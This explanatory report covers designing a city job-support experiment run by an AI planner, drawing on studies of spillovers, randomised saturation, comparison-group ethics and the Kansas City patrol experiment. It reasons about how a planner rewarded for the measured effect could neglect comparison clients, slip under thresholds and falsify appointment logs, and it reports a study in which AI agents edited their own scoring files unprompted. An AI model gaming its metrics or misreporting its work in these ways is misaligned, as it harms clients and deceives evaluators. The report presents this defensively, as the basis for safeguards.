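During the experiment, both algorithms learn from the same mixture. If the mixture helps them equally, the value of the data cancels out and the measured effect is just *d*. The table uses invented numbers.

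| Which algorithm produces the more useful data | *d* | *q*<sub>new</sub> | *q*<sub>old</sub> | True effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new one | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The old one | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, the old algorithm benefits from the new one's data, so the experiment understates the improvement. In the second row, the new algorithm depends on data that would disappear once the old algorithm was replaced, so the experiment makes a change for the worse look like an improvement.

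Brennan and colleagues looked for the bias in a test on a recommender system with millions of users. The platform gave a quarter of the countries an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Users in the other countries kept the old algorithm, but they too began to watch or read more recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The control group had drifted towards the treatment, so comparing the two groups understates the new algorithm's effect. This correlation across countries does not prove that shared data caused the drift, but the treated countries showed no similar pattern, which fits that explanation.

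Separating the data pools reduces this bias, but it leaves each algorithm less data to learn from. In the table's first row, training each algorithm only on its own half would raise the measured effect from 1 to 2, still short of 3. Brennan and colleagues simulated this remedy and two others. One assigns whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm, and the other splits both the users and the items that the algorithms can recommend. All three reduced the bias. Clustering reduced it least and gave less precise estimates, but the other two sometimes created an error in the opposite direction.

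A city may not need to know the exact size of an effect if the experiment identifies the better policy. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when an experiment can do this for bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only from the results of its picks. In their example, a platform recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. It has to try unfamiliar companies sometimes, which is called exploration, but also recommend the best one so far.

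A "greedy" algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating and never explores on purpose, so one unlucky early rating can permanently stop it from recommending the best company. Li, Wang and Wang score algorithms by regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Over *T* rounds, the expected regret of a greedy algorithm working alone grows in proportion to *T*, while that of a well-balanced algorithm grows in proportion to log *T*, which is far slower.

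When the two algorithms share data, the balanced one keeps testing all the companies and the greedy one uses the results without exploring. The greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the experiment runs, while the balanced algorithm's regret continues to grow. The greedy algorithm therefore performs better in the experiment. If the platform then used it for everyone, there would be no exploration to supply that data, and it would do much worse.

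The experiment ranks the algorithms correctly when the worse one explores too much, because that algorithm wastes recommendations on poor companies regardless of where its data comes from. Li and colleagues prove both results for standard families of algorithms, and their simulations show the same pattern.

Shared data make the new policy look better than it is if that policy is the greedy algorithm. If the usual services use the greedy algorithm instead, a good new policy may look like a failure. In the first case, the treatment group benefits from the comparison group's data and would lose that benefit at full rollout. Unlike in the case of lost vacancies, the comparison group need not be harmed.

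A planner rewarded for the measured effect could exploit this by trying unproven suggestions on comparison clients and giving coached clients only the ones that worked. The failed suggestions would hurt the comparison clients, and the coached clients would benefit from what the planner learned. This remains a prediction from the planner's incentive, because neither study involved an algorithm rewarded for the difference between the groups.

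Li and colleagues also propose that the platform gradually give the apparent winner a larger share of users and track the average result for everyone. If the average gets worse, the winner was probably benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration. The city could run a similar check by extending coaching from 20 to 30 of its 40 districts. The check would also cast doubt on the scheme that only moves jobs, since the average would stay at 40% however many districts joined. But each step would take at least six months, and the local economy could change in the meantime.

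### Randomised saturation

The city can avoid that wait by treating different shares of people in different areas at the same time. This design, called randomised saturation, is how Crépon and colleagues measured displacement. It has five steps:

1. Divide the territory into areas whose residents compete for jobs mainly with one another. The French trial used the areas served by 235 public employment offices.
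2. Put similar areas into groups. The French trial had 47 groups of five.
3. Within each group, draw lots to decide what share of eligible people will get the offer in each area. The French shares were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
4. Within each area, draw lots to decide which people get it.
5. Record the same outcome for everyone, then compare people without an offer across areas.

The next table applies this to the scheme that creates no jobs. It assumes that coached clients always have a 2-point advantage over uncoached clients in the same area, and that 40% of each area's clients find work whatever happens.

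| Share of clients coached | Coached clients in work | Uncoached clients in work | Difference | Average for the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | – | 40% |
| 25% | 41.5% | 39.5% | 2 points | 40% |
| 50% | 41% | 39% | 2 points | 40% |
| 75% | 40.5% | 38.5% | 2 points | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | – | – | 40% |

Within every mixed area, the scheme appears to add 2 points. This comparison is misleading because the results for uncoached clients, shown in their own column, get worse as more of their neighbours receive coaching. Comparing the first and last rows gives the effect of full rollout, which is zero.

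With real data, the simplest analysis combines all the areas where anyone received an offer. Leaving out adjustments for age, education and so on, Crépon and colleagues estimate

outcome = *α* + *βZ* + *δP* + error

*Z* is 1 for a person with an offer and 0 for anyone else. *P* is 1 in an area where some people have an offer and 0 elsewhere. *β* is the difference between people with and without an offer in the same area, *δ* is the spillover onto people without an offer, and *β* + *δ* is the effect of an offer compared with an area with no offers. In the three rows of the French results, these are 2.5, −2.1 and 0.4 points.

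The design measures the size of a spillover but does not identify its cause. Lost vacancies would make *δ* negative, but so would a planner that neglected uncoached clients in the coaching areas. If the planner also made services worse in the untouched areas, the estimate of *δ* would understate the harm. An evaluator therefore needs to know what services people received in every area.

This design also leaves one area in five without the policy and requires researchers to follow people who never received it, which is expensive. The French survey sampled nearly 30,000 people. Even with 235 areas, Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether displacement grew with the share treated, as the model predicts. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% affected less than a tenth of the people competing for jobs. The researchers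 combined the areas to get a clearer estimate, but this meant they could not measure that growth. The imaginary city has only 50 districts, so it would have at most ten for each share, and fewer independent areas if people often work outside their own district.

Other programmes can also interfere. In July 2008, the French ministry offered private agencies a separate, more profitable counselling contract. The agencies nearly stopped delivering the programme under test and began enrolling people from its control group in the new one, particularly where they already had offices. That help could have hidden the displacement or even made it look like a benefit, so Crépon and colleagues excluded the last three monthly intakes from their analysis.

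The method depends on spillovers staying inside the areas. Suppose coached clients also take jobs in an untouched area, lowering the job-finding rate there from 40% to 39.5%. If the rates in a half-coached area were still 41% for coached clients and 39% for uncoached clients, the city would underestimate the loss to uncoached clients (0.5 points instead of 1) and overestimate the gain to coached clients (1.5 points instead of 1), making the scheme look better than it is.

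Crépon and colleagues thought this risk was small because the areas were large and only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. They also repeated the analysis without the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas border each other, and their findings still held.

Bogotá's streets are too close together for such an assumption, so Blattman and colleagues used distance bands. Wider bands capture more displaced crime but leave fewer streets for comparison, mostly outside the busy centre. The researchers gave more weight to streets that were unlikely to end up in their band, so that central and outlying areas counted fairly. But if a burglar moved to the far side of the city, the extra crime would be counted on a comparison street and make the patrols look more effective than they were.

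If the planner trains one model on clients from every area, data from a fully coached area can change the model's suggestions in an untouched area the same week, however far apart the two areas are. The untouched area is then no longer a clean control. To measure this spillover, the city would need some areas with a separate model that never receives data from the coached clients. The ten outside districts could serve this purpose, but only if their operator does not use the planner's model.

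## Design the experiment so that the comparison group is protected

Because the city cannot rerun its experiment, it has to protect the comparison group from the start. It must decide what the group will receive, who will provide it, what the planner may know, who keeps the random draw and the results, and how services may change during the experiment.

The evidence for these protections is uneven. Researchers in Mexico used several of them in a large health experiment, and another team tested a related safeguard on AI agents that write code. The rest of the case for them is mostly reasoning from the planner's incentives.

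### Write the service floor from old records

The service floor is a written minimum standard for the comparison group's staff, money and response times. It stops the planner from openly moving advisers away or choosing a poor version of usual services. The city should base it on records from before the experiment, preferably from years before the planner took over the rosters. Otherwise the planner could lower the floor by running the offices badly for a year beforehand, much as the paper mill in Maine raised its baseline by turning down its generator for a few days.

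A single minimum for all offices would give weak protection. Suppose the 20 comparison offices have between 8 and 14 advisers each, and 200 in total. If every office must keep at least 8, the planner can still remove 40 advisers, a fifth of the total. Setting each office's minimum at its own past staffing level prevents this.

The planner could also meet the floor on headcount and waiting times while lowering the quality of the comparison group's service. It could replace experienced advisers with new recruits, or still offer appointments within a week by cutting interviews from 40 minutes to 10. The floor therefore needs to cover adviser experience and interview length too. Even a long list will miss something, such as how quickly an office gets a broken booking system repaired.

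A floor can also be too high. If the council cuts every office's budget by 5% and the floor shields the comparison districts, those districts do better than they would have without the experiment, and the measured effect shrinks. If the floor holds offices to last year's standard when the city had already planned improvements, the comparison districts do worse than they would have, and the measured effect grows. So the floor should include a dated list of changes approved before the experiment. After that, only the council should be able to lower it, and only by the same proportion in all 50 districts.

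### What the city owes the comparison group

The floor also matters for the people in the comparison districts, who did not choose to be there. In medicine, many ethicists hold that doctors may assign patients to treatments by lot only when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, a state called equipoise. A doctor owes each patient the best care known, and under equipoise the doctor does not knowingly give anyone in the trial worse care.

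Social scientists have no patients, so a similar rule for policy trials needs a different basis. The philosopher Douglas MacKay bases it on the duties of governments. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), he argues that a government owes its residents the most effective policy that respects their rights and that it could sustain if it raised and spent money justly. He calls this the "best proven" attainable policy. Researchers who run a trial for a government act as its agents, so they have the same duty.

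MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, sets out two situations in which uncertainty makes a lottery permissible:

- Experts are uncertain how every arm of the trial compares with the best proven attainable policy.
- Residents are not getting that policy and the agency has no authority to introduce it, but experts are uncertain how every arm compares with the policy residents do get.

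MacKay illustrates the second with a trial that gave 7,500 people on food assistance in Massachusetts 30 cents back for each dollar they spent on fruit and vegetables. If ordinary benefits were too low to pay for a decent diet, the US government wronged everyone who received them. But the agency running the trial could not raise benefits, and it did no further wrong by choosing at random who got the rebate.

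In the imaginary city, uncertainty about coaching justifies choosing the coaching districts at random, but not neglecting the comparison districts afterward, since no expert doubts that a three-week wait for an appointment is worse than a one-week wait. Under MacKay's argument, the city may also have to provide a minimum level of service higher than in the past. If its job-support department knows that shorter waits help and has the power and money to provide them, it should shorten waits in both the coaching and comparison districts.

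Scarcity can also justify a lottery, but only if the experimenter did not cause the shortage. In 2010, New York City drew lots among households at risk of losing their homes, and 208 got help from its prevention programme while 207 did not. Critics called this unethical, but MacKay points out that the programme was already turning away about 1,500 households a year, so the trial did not increase the number refused. A planner that takes advisers from comparison offices could not use that defence, because it would be withdrawing help that clients of those offices would otherwise have had.

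Some scholars doubt that equipoise makes sense outside medicine. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* argues that there cannot be a policy version because clinical practice and social policy rely on such different community structures. In *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, Picchio (2025) sees a related difficulty because doctors mostly agree that trials can settle their disagreements, while economists disagree about policies and about how much trials can show.

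Picchio nonetheless defends MacKay's principle, citing an experiment with mosquito nets at 20 clinics in Kenya. Before it began, prominent economists disagreed about whether more people would use the nets if they were given away or sold at a small price. The experiment found that free nets did better, and this influenced later policy. So in at least one case, a recognisable group of experts really disagreed and a trial helped to resolve the disagreement.

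MacKay's position also changed. In 2018 MacKay required equipoise for any trial of this kind, but by 2020 MacKay treated it as one of several ways to justify a lottery. The later paper *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority* is about what makes one policy superior when it improves one outcome and its effect on others is uncertain.

These disagreements are mainly about whether the city may assign people by lottery. The case for a floor needs far fewer assumptions, because a floor only forbids the city from making people worse off for the sake of a comparison. Picchio also requires that a trial be able to reduce the experts' uncertainty. A trial with a neglected comparison group may fail that test too, in which case its clients are harmed and the city learns little.

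### Decide who runs the comparison offices

The surest way to stop the planner from neglecting the comparison offices is to give them to somebody else. But a separate operator has its own managers, habits and software. If it runs an office better than the planner would, and this raises the job-finding rate by *o* points, then

measured effect = *t* − *o*

where *t* is the true effect of coaching. An operator that adds 2 points would make the coaching look useless. The planner should therefore have no part in choosing the operator. It could still influence the result if it supplied the operator's phone line or booking system.

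The alternative is to leave the planner in charge and lock the budgets and staff of both groups. Both groups then have the same operator, and the planner cannot turn 2 points into 7 by moving advisers. But locking also prevents the planner from responding to local needs, such as by sending more help to a comparison district where a factory closes. The planner can also comply with the lock and still give the comparison offices its weakest staff.

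The imaginary city combines the two, with locked budgets in the 20 comparison districts and a separate operator in the 10 outside districts. If *s* is the experiment's effect on the comparison group, then

outside districts' average − comparison group's average = *o* − *s*

A gap of 3 points could mean that the planner has made the comparison group's results 3 points worse, or that the outside operator is 3 points better. The city can tell these apart by having the operator take over at least six months before the coaching starts. If the planner is not neglecting anyone during those months, the gap equals *o*. Any later widening suggests neglect, but not conclusively, because a new operator may also improve with practice.

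The planner could spoil this check by neglecting the future comparison districts during the run-in, which would make the operator look better from the start. To prevent that, the city can choose the outside districts by lot first, then wait until the run-in ends to draw which of the other 40 will get coaching. The planner could still run all 40 badly and then restore only the coaching districts, so the floor should apply from the first day of the run-in.

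Outside districts also leave fewer places for the main comparison. Suppose job-finding rates vary across districts with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 25 districts in each group, the standard error of the measured effect, which is the typical size of its chance error, would be 0.85 points. With 20 in each group and 10 outside, it would be 0.95 points, a small loss of precision. But 10 outside districts provide only a rough check on the comparison group. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 1.2 points, so a 3-point decline in the comparison group would often be detectable, but a 1-point decline would usually be hard to distinguish from chance.

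### Limit what the planner knows

A planner that didn't know which districts were in the comparison group could not single them out. Drug trials hide group assignment with a placebo, but there is no placebo for coaching. In this city the planner also trains the coaches, books the longer meetings and finds the rooms. Deleting the word "treatment" from its files would achieve little, because it could still tell the groups apart by the length of their appointments.

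The city could use two systems that exchange no data, one to schedule coaching and one to run ordinary appointments in all 40 districts. This would be somewhat less efficient, and the second system could probably still infer which districts had coaching, only later, as coached clients stopped booking ordinary appointments. Keeping secret which of the 20 uncoached offices will count in the analysis would not help much either, since the planner could neglect all of them.

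Hiding the outcome measures makes it harder for the planner to tailor its work to them. A planner that knows the city will count jobs at six months could push coached clients into any job that lasts until then. Secrecy gives comparison clients less protection, because a long wait for an appointment harms them on almost any measure. It also makes it harder for residents to judge the experiment. A reasonable compromise is to publish the main outcome and give a sealed list of secondary ones to whoever will analyse the results.

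The city has more to gain by withholding running results from the planner. Picchio notes that clinical trials now routinely show interim analyses only to an independent monitoring committee, and not to investigators, participants or funders. Without weekly results, the planner is less likely to drift into rosters that harm the comparison group. It could still estimate the effect from attendance records and clients' reports of finding work, but less accurately, so it would learn more slowly.

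The planner does not need to know which offices an evaluator is watching closely. If it knows that the evaluator is examining 5 of the 20 comparison offices, and which 5, it can keep those fully staffed and neglect the other 15. If neglect lowers an office's score by 3 points, the group's average falls by 2.25 points, while every office the evaluator examines looks healthy. Room bookings and requests for data can reveal which offices were chosen, so the evaluator should collect the same data from every office and keep private which ones it studies in detail.

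### Keep the draw and the data with an independent body

Anyone who decides who may enter a lottery can influence its result. *A "Politically Robust" Experimental Design for Public Policy Evaluation* (King, Gakidou and colleagues, 2007) describes a Norwegian study of job training in which administrators declared so many applicants ineligible that only one more applicant remained than there were training places. A planner could do something similar by reporting that certain offices are not ready to take part. An independent body should therefore fix the list of districts, draw the lots, publish the outcome and refuse any exclusions the planner requests afterwards.

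The same body should hold the outcome data. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the equivalent protection on AI agents. The agents had to improve three prediction models and could edit the files in their workspace, including the program that calculated their score. They tried to change the scoring in half the runs, although nobody had told them to. When Atinafu and Cohen instead calculated the scores from clean copies kept outside the workspace, no tampering succeeded, though the agents may still have attempted it.

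Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripted attacks that either altered the scoring or read the test answers during training. The table shows which attacks worked under each protection.

| Protection | Altering the score | Reading the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded every time | Succeeded every time |
| Scores from clean copies | Never succeeded | Succeeded every time |
| Test answers blocked during training | Succeeded every time | Never succeeded |
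| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Clean scoring made the agents' unscripted runs take roughly 25–31% longer. The study used only two language models, both small and old by the standards of late 2026. The rate of attempted tampering was exactly 50% for both. Atinafu and Cohen split the runs equally between two agent designs, so perhaps one design always edited the scoring and the other never did. The 50% rate is therefore a poor guide to what a current planner would do. The result for the locks is more useful because it depends less on which model was trying to get past them.

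A city can protect outcome data from tampering by having the tax authority send payroll records straight to the independent body. But this doesn't protect the comparison group itself. If the planner has reduced that group's job-finding rate to 37%, the payroll records will accurately show the reduced rate.

The planner may also influence who counts as a client. Suppose 1,000 people apply for help in a comparison district and 400 of them find work. If the planner schedules registration interviews two weeks later than before, 30 of those 400 might find a job before their interview and never register. The official employment rate then falls from 40% to 38.1% (370 of 970), and the measured effect rises by almost 2 points, even though the same 400 people found work. The independent body can prevent this by counting everyone from the day they apply, using the same procedure in every district.

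### Register changes before they happen

Usual services will change during the experiment, and an evaluator needs a dated record of the kind the Facebook study lacked. The city should require the planner to register each change before making it, and the independent body should keep the register. Each entry should state the date, the districts affected, the reason and the expected effect on waiting times and staffing. The same rule should cover the coaching districts, so that the evaluator can see changes that reach only one group.

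A register makes changes visible that might otherwise go unnoticed and gives someone a chance to object, but it also slows the service down. A planner that revises its rosters every day could produce thousands of entries, and an important one would be easy to miss. If the city sets a threshold, such as any change of more than 10 adviser hours a week, the planner can stay under it by making several changes of 9 hours. The register should therefore also show the running total for each office.

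An office can also lose an adviser without the planner making a change in the ordinary sense, as when an adviser retires and the planner doesn't recruit a replacement. The city can cover such cases by requiring the planner to register as a change any vacancy that lasts more than a month.

Emergencies, such as a flood that closes an office, need an exception. The planner could act at once and register the change within 24 hours, with the measure expiring after two weeks unless a city official renews it. Because a planner might call ordinary cuts emergencies, the official should have no stake in the coaching scheme's success and should check whether emergency measures keep moving staff from the comparison districts to the coaching districts.

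### A Mexican experiment built to survive politics

Mexico's health insurance programme, Seguro Popular, shows how some of these protections work in practice. The government launched it in the early 2000s for about 50 million people without health insurance, and commissioned a Harvard-led team to evaluate it. King and colleagues knew that politics had disrupted many earlier experiments. In a previous Mexican trial of an antipoverty programme, administrators and state governors helped people living near the treatment areas get into the programme just before it started. In Kenya, parents at more than half the control schools in a trial of subsidised meals raised money to feed their own children.

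King and colleagues divided the country outside Mexico City into 12,284 areas, each around an existing or planned clinic. They then matched similar areas in pairs within the same state, and urban areas only with urban ones. To measure similarity, they used

distance = √[(**x** − **y**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **y**)]

where **x** and **y** list the characteristics of two areas, such as income, education and number of doctors, and **S** describes how those characteristics vary together. Dividing by **S** puts them all on a common scale, so that a difference in population does not swamp a difference in literacy. The final experiment had 74 pairs in seven states. A digital coin toss chose one area in each pair for a campaign to enrol families and for improvements to its clinic. The other got nothing extra.

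Pairing similar areas can keep the groups balanced when an area drops out. If politicians remove a poor rural area, the researchers can also remove its similarly poor and rural partner. This works only if the reason for removal relates to something the researchers matched on. Removing partners would not help if a planner closed whichever comparison offices were doing best.

The researchers also had to protect the random assignment from interference. After an early attempt, some states told them to discard two-thirds of the pairs, because the states wanted to keep only those in which the coin flip had chosen the area they preferred. King and colleagues explained why they had to control the assignment, then started over.

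The researchers surveyed households at about the time of the draw, when the programme could not yet have affected anyone's health, so any difference between the groups had to come from chance or a fault in the experiment. The groups matched well, except that poorer people in the areas chosen for the programme reported slightly better health than those in the control areas, and richer people reported worse. Many people in the chosen areas already knew that their area had been chosen, which may have influenced their answers, although chance could also explain the pattern. Without the early survey, the researchers might have mistaken this pattern for an effect of the programme. This is another reason for the city to use payroll records instead of asking clients how they are doing.

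The results appeared in King, Gakidou and colleagues (2009), *Public policy for the poor?*. After 10 months, 44% of households in the treatment areas had enrolled, compared with 7% in the control areas. The share of households with ruinous medical bills was 1.9 percentage points lower in the treatment areas. But King and colleagues found no effect on health or on how much people used medical services, even though officials had expected more visits to clinics to be the first sign of success. The health ministry helped to pay for the study and employed several of its authors. Harvard kept the data, however, and the lead researcher could publish without the ministry's approval. A disappointing result that reaches print is reasonable evidence that such terms work. (The programme itself lasted until 2019, when a later government dismantled it, as Serván-Mori, Gómez-Dantés and colleagues (2023)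 report in *Increase of catastrophic and impoverishing health expenditures in Mexico*.)

The city's experiment could also use matched groups, an early survey, an independent draw and a right to publish. It could repeatedly survey staffing and conditions at the clinics, as King and colleagues planned to do in both control and treated areas.

The Mexican design's safeguards would not be enough, because they mainly guarded against politicians who wanted to help the control group or choose who got the programme. King and colleagues call the design triply robust: under certain conditions, the result is still valid if only one of the matching, the random draw and the statistical adjustment is sound. But all three deal with differences that exist before the programme starts, so none corrects for someone running down the control group's services afterwards.

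Mexican states also had less reason to let services in the control areas get worse. The federal money for the programme was new, so a state could improve a clinic in one area without worsening one next door, though states had to contribute as well. The city, by contrast, has a fixed number of advisers. When King and colleagues asked states to leave the control areas alone, they explained that this would make any benefit easier to detect. That was a sensible appeal to officials tempted to extend the programme, but it would not stop a planner rewarded for the measured effect from making the control areas worse.

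### A protocol for the job-support experiment

1. **A year before coaching starts,** the council appoints an independent evaluation office. The planner does not fund, staff or advise it, and the office may publish its findings without anyone's approval.
2. **The office writes a service floor for each district** from the two years before the planner took over the rosters. It covers the number and experience of advisers, spending per client, waiting times and interview length. The council adds the changes it has already approved.
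3. **The office sorts the 50 districts into ten groups of five similar ones.** It draws one outside district from each group in public.
4. **Six months before coaching starts,** a separate operator takes over the 10 outside districts, with the same floor and none of the planner's software. The floor now applies everywhere.
5. **On the day coaching starts,** the office draws two coaching districts and two comparison districts from the four left in each group. It announces that the city chose them by lot.
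6. **The council locks staff and budgets in all 40 districts that the planner runs.** It does not tie the planner's reward to the measured effect.
7. **The office counts every client from the day they apply** and gets employment results directly from the tax authority. The planner sees no running results and does not know which offices the evaluator is studying closely.
8. **The planner registers every change to services in advance,** including any vacancy that lasts more than a month. The office publishes running totals for each district.
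9. **In an emergency,** the planner may act first and register the change within 24 hours. The measure ends after two weeks unless a city official with no stake in the scheme renews it.
10. **If a comparison office falls below its floor,** the planner must restore its services within a week, and the office records how many clients the shortfall affected. The experiment does not justify leaving them without help.

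## Check what the comparison group receives during the experiment

A service floor and locked budgets protect the comparison districts only if somebody checks what services clients there receive, because employment results can hide neglect. Suppose the local economy improves during the experiment and adds 3 points to every district's job-finding rate, while neglect takes 3 points away from the comparison districts. The comparison group finishes at 40%, its usual rate for a half-year, so it looks unaffected. The coaching districts reach 45%, and the measured effect of coaching is 5 points when the true effect is 2.

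Employment results also arrive late. If a client gets too little help in the first week, the figures will not reflect it until six months have passed, so the city has to measure the services themselves while it can still correct them. The evidence on how to do that comes from experiments in policing, education and job support, all run by people without an AI planner.

### Measure both groups in the same way

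Researchers call the difference between what the two groups receive the *treatment contrast* (Hamilton and Scrivener, 2018, *Measuring Treatment Contrast in Randomized Controlled Trials*). The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), which funds many trials in schools, expects researchers to report it. Its *Document treatment implementation and contrast* requires them to document the conditions in the comparison group and measure the essential parts of the contrast.

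One way to check is to ask both groups the same questions. Teaching slides from Northwestern University's STEPP Center give an example from a trial of CUNY ASAP, a programme that helps community college students in New York finish their degrees. In a survey of 742 students, 79.5% of the programme group and 28.8% of the comparison group had met careers or employment staff. An evaluator who surveyed only the programme group might have credited the programme with all of that group's meetings.

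Measuring the two groups differently can create a false contrast between them or hide a real one. In *Synthesizing and Extending the Results of Police Patrol Studies*, a 1985 review for the National Institute of Justice, Richard Larson and Michael Cahn complain that police researchers used "response time" for three different things. Some counted only the officers' journey, some added the delay in the control room, and some also added the time the caller took to ring. The planner's software could similarly time the wait for help from the first phone call in the coaching districts but from the registration interview in the comparison districts. The comparison group's figures would then leave out a two-week delay before registration.

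Being watched can also change how people work. If inspectors visited only the comparison offices, the advisers there might take more care than usual, which would raise that group's results and shrink the measured effect. Visiting both groups equally often should roughly cancel this out.

### The Kansas City patrol experiment

The best-known dispute about what each group in an experiment really received concerns police cars. In 1972 the police department of Kansas City, Missouri, set out to test whether officers prevent crime by driving around in marked cars between calls. Kelling, Pate and colleagues (1974), in *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, describe how the department used 15 police beats with about 148,000 residents. A computer sorted the beats into five groups of three, matched on crime, calls for service, income, ethnic composition and how often residents moved. Each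 group contained one beat of each type:

- **Reactive beats** had no preventive patrol. Cars entered only to answer calls, and between calls they patrolled the boundary or a neighbouring proactive beat.
- **Control beats** kept the usual level of one car per beat.
- **Proactive beats** had two to three times the usual level of patrol.

The experiment began on 19 July 1972. By mid-August, monitors from the department and the Police Foundation, which paid for the evaluation, could see that staffing had fallen too low, some officers were breaking the rules, and those assigned to the reactive beats were bored. The department suspended the experiment, brought in more officers, held more training, and let the bored officers do more in the proactive beats. The experiment restarted on 1 October and ran for a year.

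Kelling and colleagues then made 648 comparisons between the types of beat, covering crime, fear of crime, attitudes to the police, response times and traffic accidents. Only 40 (about 6%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. They concluded that changing the amount of patrol, within the range they tested, had no effect.

That conclusion depends on the amount of patrol having actually changed. Larson pointed out in 1975 that police cars still came into the reactive beats to answer calls, and that a burglar who sees a police car doesn't know why it is there. Using simple probability models of how often cars would pass, he concluded that the experiment probably hadn't reduced police presence in those beats by much.

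Residents of all three types of beat gave similar answers about how much patrolling they saw and how much they wanted. Kelling and colleagues took this to mean that patrol did not affect satisfaction with the police. Larson and Cahn's review suggests instead that residents noticed no difference because patrolling differed little between the beats. The survey results alone don't show which explanation is right.

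The original researchers, Pate, Kelling and Brown, rejected the criticism in *A response to "what happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?"* (1975), maintaining that the visibility of patrol in the reactive beats fell markedly over the year. The sociologist Barbara Risman later supported them. Risman applied Larson's own model to the miles that cars covered in an eight-hour shift and found a gap between the reactive and proactive beats large enough that any effect of patrol on crime should have shown up. Larson replied in *Critiquing Critiques* (1982) that Risman's article contained many arithmetical and conceptual errors and addressed only one of ten main arguments. Larson added that closer monitoring would have caught violations promptly and could have prevented much of the controversy.

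That last point seems right regardless of which side was correct about mileage. The Kansas City team monitored patrols using observers in the cars, dispatch records, and reports of officers' activities. But it had no continuous record of where every car was, because the technology for that was not yet in use, so both sides had to rely partly on estimates.

Doubt about the reactive beats remained after the dispute, and Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) left them out when they reanalysed the original crime data in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*. They compared only the proactive and control beats, and combined types of crime into broader categories, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Their results are not clear-cut but suggest a modest benefit from patrol. Newer studies also support a benefit. The College of Policing's *Increasing police patrols over large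 areas* (2025) summarises a review of 17 studies, also led by Weisburd, in which crime fell by 9% where police increased patrols, relative to places where they did not. For almost half a century, many people had taken the Kansas City experiment as evidence that ordinary patrol did nothing.

If Larson was right, contamination hid an effect in Kansas City because patrol reached beats that were supposed to go without it, which made the beats more alike. Control groups are often contaminated in trials of job programmes too. *Flawed Social Experiments* (Greenberg and Barnow, 2013) describes a Danish trial in which almost a quarter of the control group got the job training they were meant to be denied. In a British trial, young unemployed people were supposed to get more intensive training and counselling than a control group, but the two groups ended up with similar services.

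A planner rewarded for the measured effect would make what the two groups receive less alike. Evaluators who have learned from experiments where the groups became too similar mostly worry about too small a difference, and they may take a large one as a sign that the programme was well run.

### Put a number on the contrast

The first decision is what to count. Larson and Cahn's review explains why the number of police cars is a poor measure of patrol. Suppose one car spends four hours of an eight-hour shift answering calls and the other four on patrol. Adding a second car doesn't create more calls, so the two cars still spend four of their combined 16 hours on calls, which leaves 12 for patrol, three times as many as before.

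A staff cut at a job-support office can reduce help for clients by a larger share than it reduces staff. Ten advisers working 35 hours each provide 350 hours a week. If registration and paperwork take 140 of those hours, 210 are left for helping clients. When the planner removes two advisers, the paperwork still takes 140 hours, so only 140 are left for clients. Cutting staff by a fifth has therefore cut help by a third. An evaluator should count the hours of help clients receive as well as the number of advisers.

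To compare the contrast across services measured in different units, evaluators can divide it by the usual spread between clients. This is the idea behind "achieved relative strength", an index from a 2009 article by Hulleman and Cordray that came out of the project in IES's *Assessing intervention fidelity randomized field experiments*:

achieved relative strength = (average service in treatment group − average service in comparison group) / standard deviation of service

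Suppose the city's plan gives each coached client 8 hours with a caseworker over six months and each comparison client the usual 4. If the standard deviation is 2 hours, the planned strength is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. The table shows what might happen instead.

| What happens | Hours per coached client | Hours per comparison client | Achieved relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 8 | 4 | 2 |
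| The coaching falls short | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| The coaching is more generous than planned | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| The comparison group is neglected | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| The coaching falls short and the comparison group is neglected | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A strength of 3 could mean generous coaching or a comparison group that got half its usual help. The last row is worse because the index matches the plan exactly even though both groups got 2 hours less than they should have. The index helps the evaluator notice that something has changed, but the evaluator always needs the two averages behind it and a separate standard for judging each one. For the comparison group, that standard is the service floor, with the outside districts as a second check.

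A change in the standard deviation can also hide neglect. If the planner neglects some comparison clients badly and others not at all, hours vary more from client to client. With averages of 8 and 2 hours and a standard deviation that has grown from 2 to 3, the index is 6/3 = 2, which again doesn't show the neglect. The city can avoid this by using the standard deviation from before the experiment throughout.

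### Four sources of evidence

The table lists sources the evaluation office can use to find out what clients receive, from the easiest for the planner to influence to the hardest. This order is inferred from who produces each kind of evidence, since no study cited here compares them.

| Source | What it can show | How the planner could still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and budget records | Who is paid, at what grade and for which office | List an adviser at a comparison office who spends the day helping coached clients by phone |
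| Client surveys | Waiting times, number and length of meetings, what the adviser offered | Affect who is on the client list, or send messages that change how people answer |
| Unannounced visits | Advisers present, queues, cancelled appointments | Work out when visits will happen |
| Test clients | What a person with a known problem is actually offered | Recognise the test clients |

Payroll records are still worth having. They are cheap, and because they come from the finance department and cover every office every month, they will show an open transfer of staff, though not whether an interview lasted 40 minutes or 10.

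Clients know roughly how long their interviews lasted. The evaluation office should draw the survey sample from everyone who applied for help, as it does when it counts clients. It should ask soon after each meeting, because few people remember months later how long they waited.

A test client is a trained person who applies for help with a prepared story and writes down everything that happens. The evaluation office can give two test clients the same story, such as being a warehouse worker with a bad back, and send one to a coaching district and the other to a comparison district in the same week. The client in the coaching district should also get coaching, but both should wait about as long for a first appointment and be told of the same training courses.

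Test clients can also expose false records, because the office can compare their notes with the planner's log of the same appointments. If the log records 40 minutes for a meeting that lasted 15, the office has reason to doubt the other entries too.

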